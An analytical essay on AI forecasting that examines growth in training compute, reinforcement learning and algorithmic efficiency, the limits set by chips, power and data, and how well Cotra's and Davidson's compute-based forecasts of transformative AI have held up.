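Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to use the same methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Experiments on a larger model take longer and use more chips, and good post-training data takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably regarded it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

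The cost of running the model may have mattered too. By the prices Lockwood lists, OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. But OpenAI could have cut the running cost by training a small model to imitate a large one, so the running cost isn't a complete explanation.

GPT-5's smaller final run doesn't mean that it took less computing to develop. In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI, so the final run is a poor measure of how much a company is investing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

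GPT-5's size is also weak evidence that more pre-training had stopped improving models. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compared eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. The relationship between their compute and benchmark scores predicted how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and GPT-4.5 gained at least that much. However, OpenAI also had two years between the two models to improve its algorithms. If better algorithms produced some of the gain, the extra compute contributed less than the comparison suggests.

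Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest known training run grew 24-fold. A forecaster who inferred compute from capability would therefore have overestimated how much the best models used.

Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger runs, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which led the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in September 2026, but there is no estimate of its training compute to check the prediction against. Astra is certainly not a GPT-6 in Cotra's sense, which would require ten thousand times GPT-4's compute. That would be 2.1e29 FLOP, or about 11 years of training on Colossus 2.

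### Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning

AI companies also announce tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, which makes up much of the post-training of reasoning models. OpenAI said it had increased this compute by another order of magnitude while developing o3, and xAI made a similar claim for Grok 4. Such an increase can add very little to the total. Suppose that a model starts with 100 units of pre-training and one of post-training, and that only post-training grows:

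| Post-training compute | Total compute | Multiple of previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 |

The first tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, but the third multiplies it by more than five. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, they would reach the bottom row within a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected that such growth could continue for little more than another year.

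Grok 4 may be an example of the early stage, when reinforcement learning compute can grow tenfold while total training compute grows much less. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4 took 1.5e26 FLOP more than training Grok 3. If the whole difference came from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, Grok 3 would have used about 1.7e25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, or 5% of its total. That is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

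The early increases in reinforcement learning seem to have improved models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Most of this gain also came while additional reinforcement learning took little compute, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by going from 100 units to 1,000, which takes as much compute as a large increase in pre-training.

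Further increases need chips and also tasks with reliable scoring for the model to practise on. Epoch AI suggests that the time it takes to build these tasks may be what keeps reinforcement learning from growing even faster.

### How long a tenfold step takes and what it costs

Training compute has grown more regularly from year to year than from one named model to the next. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and in 2024 it recommended a figure of four to five times a year. Its current estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from four to six. A tenfold step takes 17 months at fivefold growth, 20 months at fourfold and 15 months at sixfold. A hundredfold step, which is a full GPT generation in the old sense, would take twice as long, or almost three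 years at fivefold growth.

A training run with ten times the compute of the last one costs less than ten times as much, because chips improve between runs. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Over 17 months, that is a factor of 1.77, so a run with ten times the compute costs about 5.7 times as much. Epoch AI also estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, or 6.0-fold over the same period.

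Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI. If compute and costs continue to grow at these rates, the next three tenfold steps look like this:

| Training FLOP | Date | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5e26 (Grok 4) | July 2025 | $0.5 billion |
| 5e27 | December 2026 | about $3 billion |
| 5e28 | May 2028 | $16–18 billion |
| 5e29 | October 2029 | $90–110 billion |

Hardware prices don't fall smoothly, so a particular step could cost noticeably more or less. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

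### Compute overhang

A compute overhang exists when developers could train a much larger model by spending more on chips that are already available. According to Habryka's summary of the 2023 debate, developers had substantial room to do this, but within a few years further growth would require the whole semiconductor industry to expand faster. Compute would then grow more slowly, because building chip factories takes much longer than increasing a purchasing budget.

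One measure of the overhang is the share of the world's AI chips that a single training run occupies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the total computing power of NVIDIA chips at 2.3-fold a year. The table below applies that rate to all AI chips, starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, and assumes that each run lasts six months at 40% of the chips' maximum speed.

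| Training FLOP | Date | H100-equivalents needed | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 | July 2025 | 80,000 | 0.6% |
| 5e27 | December 2026 | 800,000 | 2% |
| 5e28 | May 2028 | 8 million | 5% |
| 5e29 | October 2029 | 80 million | 17% |

Each tenfold step takes up about three times as large a share of the world's chips as the one before. The first two steps leave most chips for other uses. The third needs a larger share than OpenAI probably used at the end of 2025 for research, training and customers combined, a share Epoch AI estimates at somewhat over a tenth.

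Developers seem to be using up the overhang more slowly than Cotra expected. She said in 2023 that a training run would cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. The largest known run two years later cost $500 million, and even a run on the fivefold trend would cost only about $3 billion in December 2026. Companies have kept building data centres while their final training runs grew more slowly, so Epoch AI thinks growth in training compute could come back "with a vengeance".

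The overhang makes forecasts more sensitive to the compute requirement. Developers could reach 5e28 FLOP while compute is still growing quickly, but if transformative AI needs a hundred times more, part of the increase will have to wait for new chips. In the debate, Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before the overhang ran out. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs by then. In Erdil's median scenario, training runs would reach 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP in five to ten years, after which supply would make further growth increasingly difficult. He didn't expect 1e30 FLOP to be enough.

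### Limits on further steps

Money is not yet a hard limit. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A $3 billion run would take about 8% of Anthropic's spending at the current annual rate, and a $16–18 billion run over 40%. The $90–110 billion run would cost more than twice the annual total. Budgets therefore have to keep growing quickly to cover the third step, and perhaps the second.

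A company also has to build or rent the data centre before it can start training. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has a capital cost of $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than a six-month run of 5e27 FLOP would need. If the site is useful for five years, six months of use accounts for $3.5 billion of that cost, which is consistent with the $3 billion estimate above. But the owner still has to finance the full $35 billion and find enough work for the site during the other four and a half years.

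Chip production can support at least one more scale-up. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than Colossus 2 has in total. But the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

AI companies also need these chips to serve customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI, May 2026) found that demand for the tokens AI models produce appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that can sell all the output of its chips loses revenue when it uses them for training instead. Better hardware relieves some of this pressure. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

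Power and construction may slow growth sooner. New Carlisle has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, which is more power than a million American homes use. At the same efficiency, 8 million H100-equivalents would need over 12 gigawatts, and 80 million would need about 125. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figures would be lower, but such an increase would still require power for many more sites.

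A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for early 2028 must already be under construction. Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times Colossus 2's capacity. If the fivefold trend continues, the largest run then would use 2.8e28 FLOP, which would occupy all of Hyperion for seven months. To finish sooner, a developer would have to train across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

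Longer training runs have made up for some of the shortage of chips, but runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions, partly because the field moves so fast that a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it's finished. The computing power that developers use for frontier runs is growing about 2.4-fold a year, close to the growth rate of the world's chip stock. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would also grow about 2.4-fold a year, and a tenfold step would take 32 months instead of 17.

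Developers can't avoid this limit just by adding chips, because of latency, the delay in sending data between them. Each training step starts from the result of the last. More chips can process more examples within a step, but they still have to exchange their results before the next step begins. For example, if each step takes at least one second, a run of ten million steps takes at least 116 days, however many chips it uses. Processing more examples per step can reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point, because the network learns less per example from very large batches. Tootoonchian also said that the next tenfold increase after GPT-4.5 would need better fault tolerance, because more chips fail during a run that uses more of them.

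Text could run short at about the same time as sites and power. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7e28 FLOP. On the fivefold trend, training runs would reach this size in early 2028. Developers could go further by repeating text, generating more of it with other models or shifting compute to reinforcement learning, but none of these is certain to help as much as new human writing.

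Epoch AI nevertheless expects the current trends to continue through 2030. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would reach about 1.6e30 FLOP by mid-2030, 40 times more than the 4e28 FLOP it would reach at 2.4-fold growth. The larger run would cost $210–260 billion and occupy about 30% of the world's AI chips for six months. Fivefold growth until 2030 is therefore physically possible, but only if one developer can pay for and obtain that share of the chips. If the chip stock continues to grow 2.3-fold a year, a six-month run on the fivefold trend would need every AI chip in the world by about early 2032. Using the chips for a full year would postpone that limit by only about 11 months.

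## Algorithmic efficiency and how the estimates have held up

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms make effective compute grow even faster. Estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because the studies measure different things. Cotra's forecast date depended heavily on this rate, which was the input she had researched least.

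### Measuring the gain

To measure efficiency, researchers choose a level of performance and find how much compute an older method and a newer one each need to reach it. The ratio gives a yearly factor:

yearly gain = (compute for older method ÷ compute for newer method)^(1 ÷ years between them)

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates how quickly image recognition algorithms became more efficient. According to Cotra's summary, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 network. The 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. This is a gain of 44^(1/7), or about 1.7-fold, a year, so the compute needed halved roughly every 16 months.

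Hernandez and Brown trained the networks themselves, so they knew how much compute each one used. But matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and recognising images is a narrow task. Even for image recognition, a 2022 estimate made with a different method is higher, at 2.5-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 1.8 to 6. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses this estimate.

Retraining hundreds of language models would cost too much, so later studies relied on published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every eight to nine months, which is usually rounded to a threefold gain per year. The study attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models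 and datasets, and 5–40% to better algorithms.

Its statistical model wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the study's authors concedes that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

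Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided depending on a single test. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale, then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a training recipe but differ in size. They averaged 0.168. The remaining term, b, represents the quality of the algorithms and data, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

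This estimate depends on a slope Ho and colleagues measured on only twelve models from one company. The estimate is about 4 with the slope from Llama 2 and about 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1, because a flatter slope means extra compute explains less of the improvement and better methods explain more. The full range is 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

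The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly other developers reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. For each benchmark score, the author found the model that had reached it with the least compute by each date, then fitted a line to the results. The median efficiency gain was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold.

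Some of these lines go through only two or three models, and the individual estimates range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 5^12-fold in a year, or more than 200-million-fold.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the MIRI result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When MIRI's author left them out, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and because reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. He agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching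 up to existing models. The two then made nearly the same forecast, that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Six image classifiers, retrained to match AlexNet | 1.7 | |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published results on predicting text | about 3 | 1.5–64 |
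| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on a scale made from 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | The cheapest models to reach a score that others had already reached | 16–60 | 2–200, in the author's overall forecast |

Developers who are catching up can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The leading developer has no better model to learn from, so MIRI's figures shouldn't go into a forecast of when somebody will first train a transformative system.

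*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against being reassured by estimates that happen to agree. It lists three with halving times of six to eight months, but notes that two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They were trying to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in language models' efficiency that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

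The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove one feature from a model and measure how much more compute it then needs. Most of the features tested on small models reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the features made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one with the older design. Multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

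They then compared two designs at different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. One was the transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, and the other was the LSTM, which it replaced. To reach a fairly poor level of performance, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. To reach a better level, it needed only a twenty-ninth. Extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the following gains:

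- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla scaling law, which led developers to use more data for a model of a given size
- 2.6-fold from all the other changes they included.

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, and both save more as compute increases. At 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

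The transformer's advantage grows because its performance improves faster with compute. If excess loss falls in proportion to C^−p for the older design and C^−q for the transformer, where C is training compute and q > p, the transformer needs compute proportional to C^(p/q) to match an older model trained with C. Its advantage therefore grows as C^(1 − p/q).

If p/q is 0.65, for example, each tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.2 times larger. A developer who adopts the newer design once and then increases compute 4.1-fold a year will measure a further gain of about 1.6-fold every year without inventing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same rate, 63% a year, when they compared successive transformers with LSTMs. These were mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. Compared with ordinary transformers,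 the same models had a constant twofold advantage, so the yearly gain was zero.

A forecaster therefore can't use one yearly factor to convert every training run into effective compute, because the right factor depends on the methods of the base year. GPT-3 was already a transformer in 2020, so a conversion to 2020 terms shouldn't include the large gain over LSTMs. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the other two items give at most a tenfold gain since 2020 at 2023 compute levels, while a threefold gain each year would compound to 243-fold over five years. Their estimates leave out better data and post-training, which could account for much of the difference.

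The factor also depends on the size of the training run. A requirement such as 3e34 FLOP with 2020 methods is a prediction about how those methods would perform at a scale where nobody has tried them. If they improve less with compute than newer methods do, the factor could be far larger at 3e34 FLOP than at 1e22.

Efficiency gains may also depend on growth in raw compute. With the exponent in the example, if compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency relative to the older design grows 1.8-fold a year. If compute grows only 2.4-fold, efficiency grows 1.4-fold. A shortage of chips or power would then slow both compute growth and efficiency gains. It could also slow the discovery of new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test.

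However, the evidence for scale dependence comes from very small models. Reaching even 2023 levels of compute requires extrapolating by several orders of magnitude, and a modest error in the LSTM's exponent would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and hardly anybody has done the same for LSTMs, so more careful tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

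Better data may also explain much of the progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment, published in September 2026, that paired public model recipes with public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 1e19 FLOP, changing the data gave a 12-fold gain, and changing the model gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a gain of only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

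The experimenters expected some improvements in model design to matter more in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues had found. They thought careful data filtering might matter less, because a large model can learn from nearly anything useful, and heavy filtering leaves too little text. Extrapolating from these small runs could therefore understate the gains from model design and overstate the gains from filtering, and the runs don't show which error is larger.

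Epoch AI's essay also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does. The essay's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Scoring Cotra and Davidson

The compute used in the largest known training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year, from 3.1e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025. Effective compute grew 12- or 13-fold a year if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, and 25-fold if it improved sixfold.

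Cotra had expected much slower progress. She assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, or improve by only 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. She also capped the total improvement this century at two to five orders of magnitude. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which she lengthened because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet test their methods on a transformative model.

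In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concludes that this was where Cotra's forecast went wrong. He reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Crox's comparison, which concerns Davidson's model, gives 2.5-fold as the expected growth and 12-fold as the actual growth.

| | Expected growth a year | Measured growth a year | Underestimate after five years |
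|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6 | 10.7 (3.6 for compute × 3.0 for algorithms) | about 230-fold |
| Crox | 2.5 | 12 (about 4 × 3) | about 2,500-fold |

The two measured rates are nearly the same, because both use Epoch AI's threefold gain for algorithms and they differ only slightly on raw compute. Most of the disagreement is about what the forecasters had expected, which depends on the period. Davidson's simplest calculation has effective compute growing about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold later, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply out to about 2.5-fold. The figure of 3.6 is a reasonable middle value between Davidson's two rates, but it is also Alexander's figure for the measured growth of raw compute, so one of the two could be a mistake.

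How much of the error comes from algorithms depends on whose totals are used. Alexander estimates that Cotra and Davidson expected algorithmic efficiency to improve about 1.3-fold a year, compared with a measured threefold. On a logarithmic scale, this gap accounts for roughly three quarters of the underestimate using Alexander's totals, but only about half using Crox's. The rest of the underestimate on Crox's totals comes from forecasting too little growth in raw compute.

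Alexander also overstates the effect of the correction. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI once Crox puts in Epoch AI's growth rates. Those rates alone moved full automation only to late 2034, and the 2030 forecast also depends on Crox's much lower compute requirement.

Nobody can yet check the forecast dates. Alexander calls Cotra's median about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with other people's current forecasts, which could also be wrong. The growth rates can now be checked against five years of data. The threefold figure is uncertain, but most of the estimates for language models are well above Cotra's 1.2 to 1.4, and even the 1.57-fold gain in small pre-training runs is higher.

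### Whether the model could have given any date

A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective suggested that a better estimate of algorithmic progress might not have changed Cotra's answer. The commenter reasoned that if social pressure had largely determined the date, she would have adjusted another parameter to keep it. The commenter did not accuse her of doing this deliberately.

Someone, apparently Alexander, replied that Cotra had little freedom with this parameter because only one suitable study existed, and that even rounding its result up instead of down would have left her date far too late. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision had moved the date by about ten years through several other changes, which is a fair point about the model as a whole. Cotra had some choice over the algorithmic rate too, since Hernandez and Brown had also reported faster gains for some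 transformers and reinforcement learning systems.

The same dispute arose in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). Kokotajlo recalled that setting each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought correct gave a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people were probably starting from an intuition and choosing parameters to match. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuition, though he agreed that forecasters often fit models to their intuitions.

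Because of this flexibility, a date from the model deserves no more confidence than its inputs. The model is still useful because people can check some of those inputs separately, as they have now done with the growth of effective compute. Alexander cites a related criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute, and Hobbhahn argued that ranges would have shown how uncertain her date was. He also correctly expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, although he was writing two years later. The compute requirement is harder to check than either of these inputs.

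### Present compute and the published requirements

Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in 2025 can be converted to 2020 terms by multiplying it by five years of efficiency gains:

- At threefold a year, 5e26 × 3^5 ≈ 1e29 FLOP.
- At sixfold a year, 5e26 × 6^5 ≈ 4e30 FLOP.

On a 2022 base, the same run comes to 1.4e28 or 1.1e29 FLOP. The table shows how many tenfold increases in effective compute separate the run from each requirement.

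| Requirement | Base year | FLOP | Steps left at 3-fold | Steps left at 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime | 2020 | 1e28 | passed | passed |
| Cotra, short horizon | 2020 | 1e31 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Cotra, genome | 2020 | 3e33 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 2020 | 3e34 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Cotra, long horizon | 2020 | 1e38 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Cotra, evolution | 2020 | 1e41 | 11.9 | 10.4 |
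| Direct Approach, slowdown of 250, either fit | 2022 | 3e25 or 5e26 | passed | passed |
| Direct Approach, slowdown of 50, corrected fit | 2022 | 2.4e29 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Direct Approach, slowdown of 50, original fit | 2022 | 1.7e31 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Direct Approach, median of full model, corrected fit | 2022 | 1e34 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Barnett's own estimate | 2023 | 1e32 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Crox | 2022 | 2e32 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
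| Davidson | 2022 | 1e36 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| GATE | 2025 | 3e36 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

If GATE's figure, which comes from Cotra, really refers to 2020 methods, 7.4 steps remain at threefold gains and 5.9 at sixfold.

Assuming threefold gains in algorithmic efficiency, Grok 4 exceeded the median of the lifetime anchor by a factor of about 12, yet AI has not transformed the world economy. This counts against the anchor, but Cotra gave it only 5% of her probability. Ruling out everything below its median would remove about 2.5 percentage points from her overall distribution, plus a little from the short-horizon anchor. Assuming sixfold gains, Grok 4 is also close to the median of the short-horizon anchor, which had 20% of her probability, so the lack of a transformation is stronger evidence against her distribution.

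The test is also incomplete. Cotra allowed researchers two to five years to experiment with a given level of compute, and less time than that has passed since Grok 4. Her requirement leaves out the engineering lag and diffusion. If algorithmic efficiency has improved 1.57-fold a year, as in the small pre-training runs, Grok 4's compute is equivalent to only 5e27 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is below the lifetime median.

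Passing the Direct Approach's lowest values is more informative, because Barnett and Besiroglu meant their method to give an upper bound. If human judges needed 250 times as much text as an ideal judge, models at this scale should already write scientific papers that experts can't distinguish from human ones. On the method's assumptions, they should also be able to do the research behind those papers. Unless only engineering work is missing, either human judges need less text than that, or a model can imitate a paper without being able to do the research.

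Each remaining step is a tenfold increase in effective compute, which takes less time than a tenfold increase in raw compute. If raw compute continues to grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a step takes about ten months, and training runs would reach the medium-horizon anchor in early 2030. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, they would reach it in early 2028, because Grok 4 would already be closer to the anchor and each step would take only eight months. If raw compute grew just 2.4-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the date would be late 2031. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year in total, as in Crox's account of Davidson's model, it would be about 2039.

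These dates use only the central estimates of efficiency. Ho and colleagues' range runs from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, so Grok 4's training run would equal between 5e26 and 1.6e35 FLOP in 2020 terms. The lower figure is below all six of Cotra's medians, and the higher one is above four of them.

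## Arguments about how long the engineering work takes

A laboratory can reach the compute requirement and still have a model too unreliable for real work. Forecasters disagree about how much time to allow for the remaining engineering. Some add a few years to the date of the training run, while others think the allowance should grow with the length of the forecast.

### Scale and schlep

In 2023, Cotra and Piper divided the causes of recent progress in language models into "scale" and "schlep" in a post on Planned Obsolescence, their blog about AI. Scale means training larger models on more data with more compute, and using that compute more efficiently. Schlep is the engineering work that turns the resulting model into a usable system. They thought scale had contributed far more, but they expected schlep alone to bring major economic change within a decade, even if nobody trained a model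 larger than GPT-4.

Cotra and Piper's main example is ChatGPT. Before OpenAI released it in November 2022, anyone with an account could use InstructGPT, which relied on the same basic technology. But its test page was full of settings with names like "frequency penalty", and few people besides researchers tried it. ChatGPT replaced the settings with a plain chat window and had 100 million users within two months. They attribute the difference to presentation, ease of use and marketing.

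OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT specifically for conversation, so the comparison is imperfect. It still shows that people may ignore a capability until somebody does some fairly simple work on it. But it is a poor guide to how long harder work takes. ChatGPT could spread without being dependable because its users can ignore a bad answer, while a program that pays insurance claims would have to be dependable before it could spread.

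Engineers also can't do some of the engineering work until models are large enough. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This takes very little effort and improves results in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, but it works only on sufficiently large models and helps the largest ones most. Engineers who tried it on a small model would have wrongly concluded that it was useless.

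When an AI agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks good engineering or a large enough model. Auto-GPT, an early agent, repeatedly prompted a language model to work towards a goal. Users complained that it kept finding reasons to do more research instead of starting the task. Cotra and Piper expected both better engineering and larger models to help, so Auto-GPT's failure did not show how much of either it needed.

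### Three views of the delay

In the debate that Habryka moderated later in 2023, Cotra said the lack of good products built on language models had surprised her for several years. It took until 2023 for products to reach the level she had naively pictured for 2021. She concluded that "actually making stuff work is a huge pain", and she expected the same trouble with AI engineers. She thought a system that seemed to do an engineer's job would not immediately make research ten times faster, because the laboratory would first have to fit it into existing work, improve it, and then reorganise the work to make better use of it.

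Kokotajlo admitted a similar mistake. He had assumed that at least one laboratory would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI, but he now thought that schlep and a lack of conviction might hold laboratories back more than compute would over the next five years. He thought this delayed AGI by only a few years, because laboratories would not have to turn their AI engineers into products for the general public, and AI that could do an engineer's job could also do much of the schlep.

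This last argument is strong for the parts of schlep that are programming. An AI engineer could write the software that connects a model to an insurer's records, but it would still have to wait for next winter's unusual claims to test the system, and for a regulator to approve it. Automation should therefore shorten the delay most where tests are quick and no outside approval is needed, as in much AI research.

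Erdil expected the AI of 2033 to be very good at some things and strangely bad at others, much as GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play noughts and crosses. Engineers would gradually fix these faults while hardware and algorithms improved, and AI would take over more and more tasks. Kokotajlo asked why this should take 30 years instead of 3 or 300. Erdil replied that he was using intuition to give the odds at which he would bet, and that he saw a one in three chance of it taking more than 75 years. He also expected a further delay before people widely used even perfect copies of a worker, and automated engineering would do little to shorten that delay.

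### Whether the planning fallacy applies to trends

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine each step going well. The participants also called it Hofstadter's law, a joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil thought forecasters should normally correct for this by multiplying the whole estimated wait, and that adding a fixed number of years was a bad method unless something particular to the field justified it.

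Kokotajlo replied that the fallacy affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, not those made by extending a trend. He said nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for setbacks. He did lengthen his shortest scenarios, which he had imagined step by step. He could easily imagine AGI arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got his median of 2027.

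Cotra's experience with products doesn't settle which rule is right. If she formed her expectation in 2020, she expected to wait one year but waited three, which is both two years longer and three times as long as expected.

Suppose another forecaster expects transformative AI in ten years. Eight of those years come from extending the trend in effective compute to the requirement, and two come from imagining the engineering work step by step. The two ways of describing Cotra's error give very different corrections:

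| Correction | Total wait |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| Add two years | 12 years |
| Triple the engineering only | 14 years |
| Triple the whole forecast | 30 years |

The two corrections that don't change the trend differ by only two years. Tripling the trend as well adds another 16 years, so nearly all of the disagreement is about whether the trend needs correcting.

Kokotajlo is right that multiplying a trend-based forecast to allow for delays usually counts the same setbacks twice, because the past growth of training compute already reflects late data centres and failed runs. Effective compute grew much faster than Cotra had forecast, so an extra allowance for delay would have made that part of her forecast worse.

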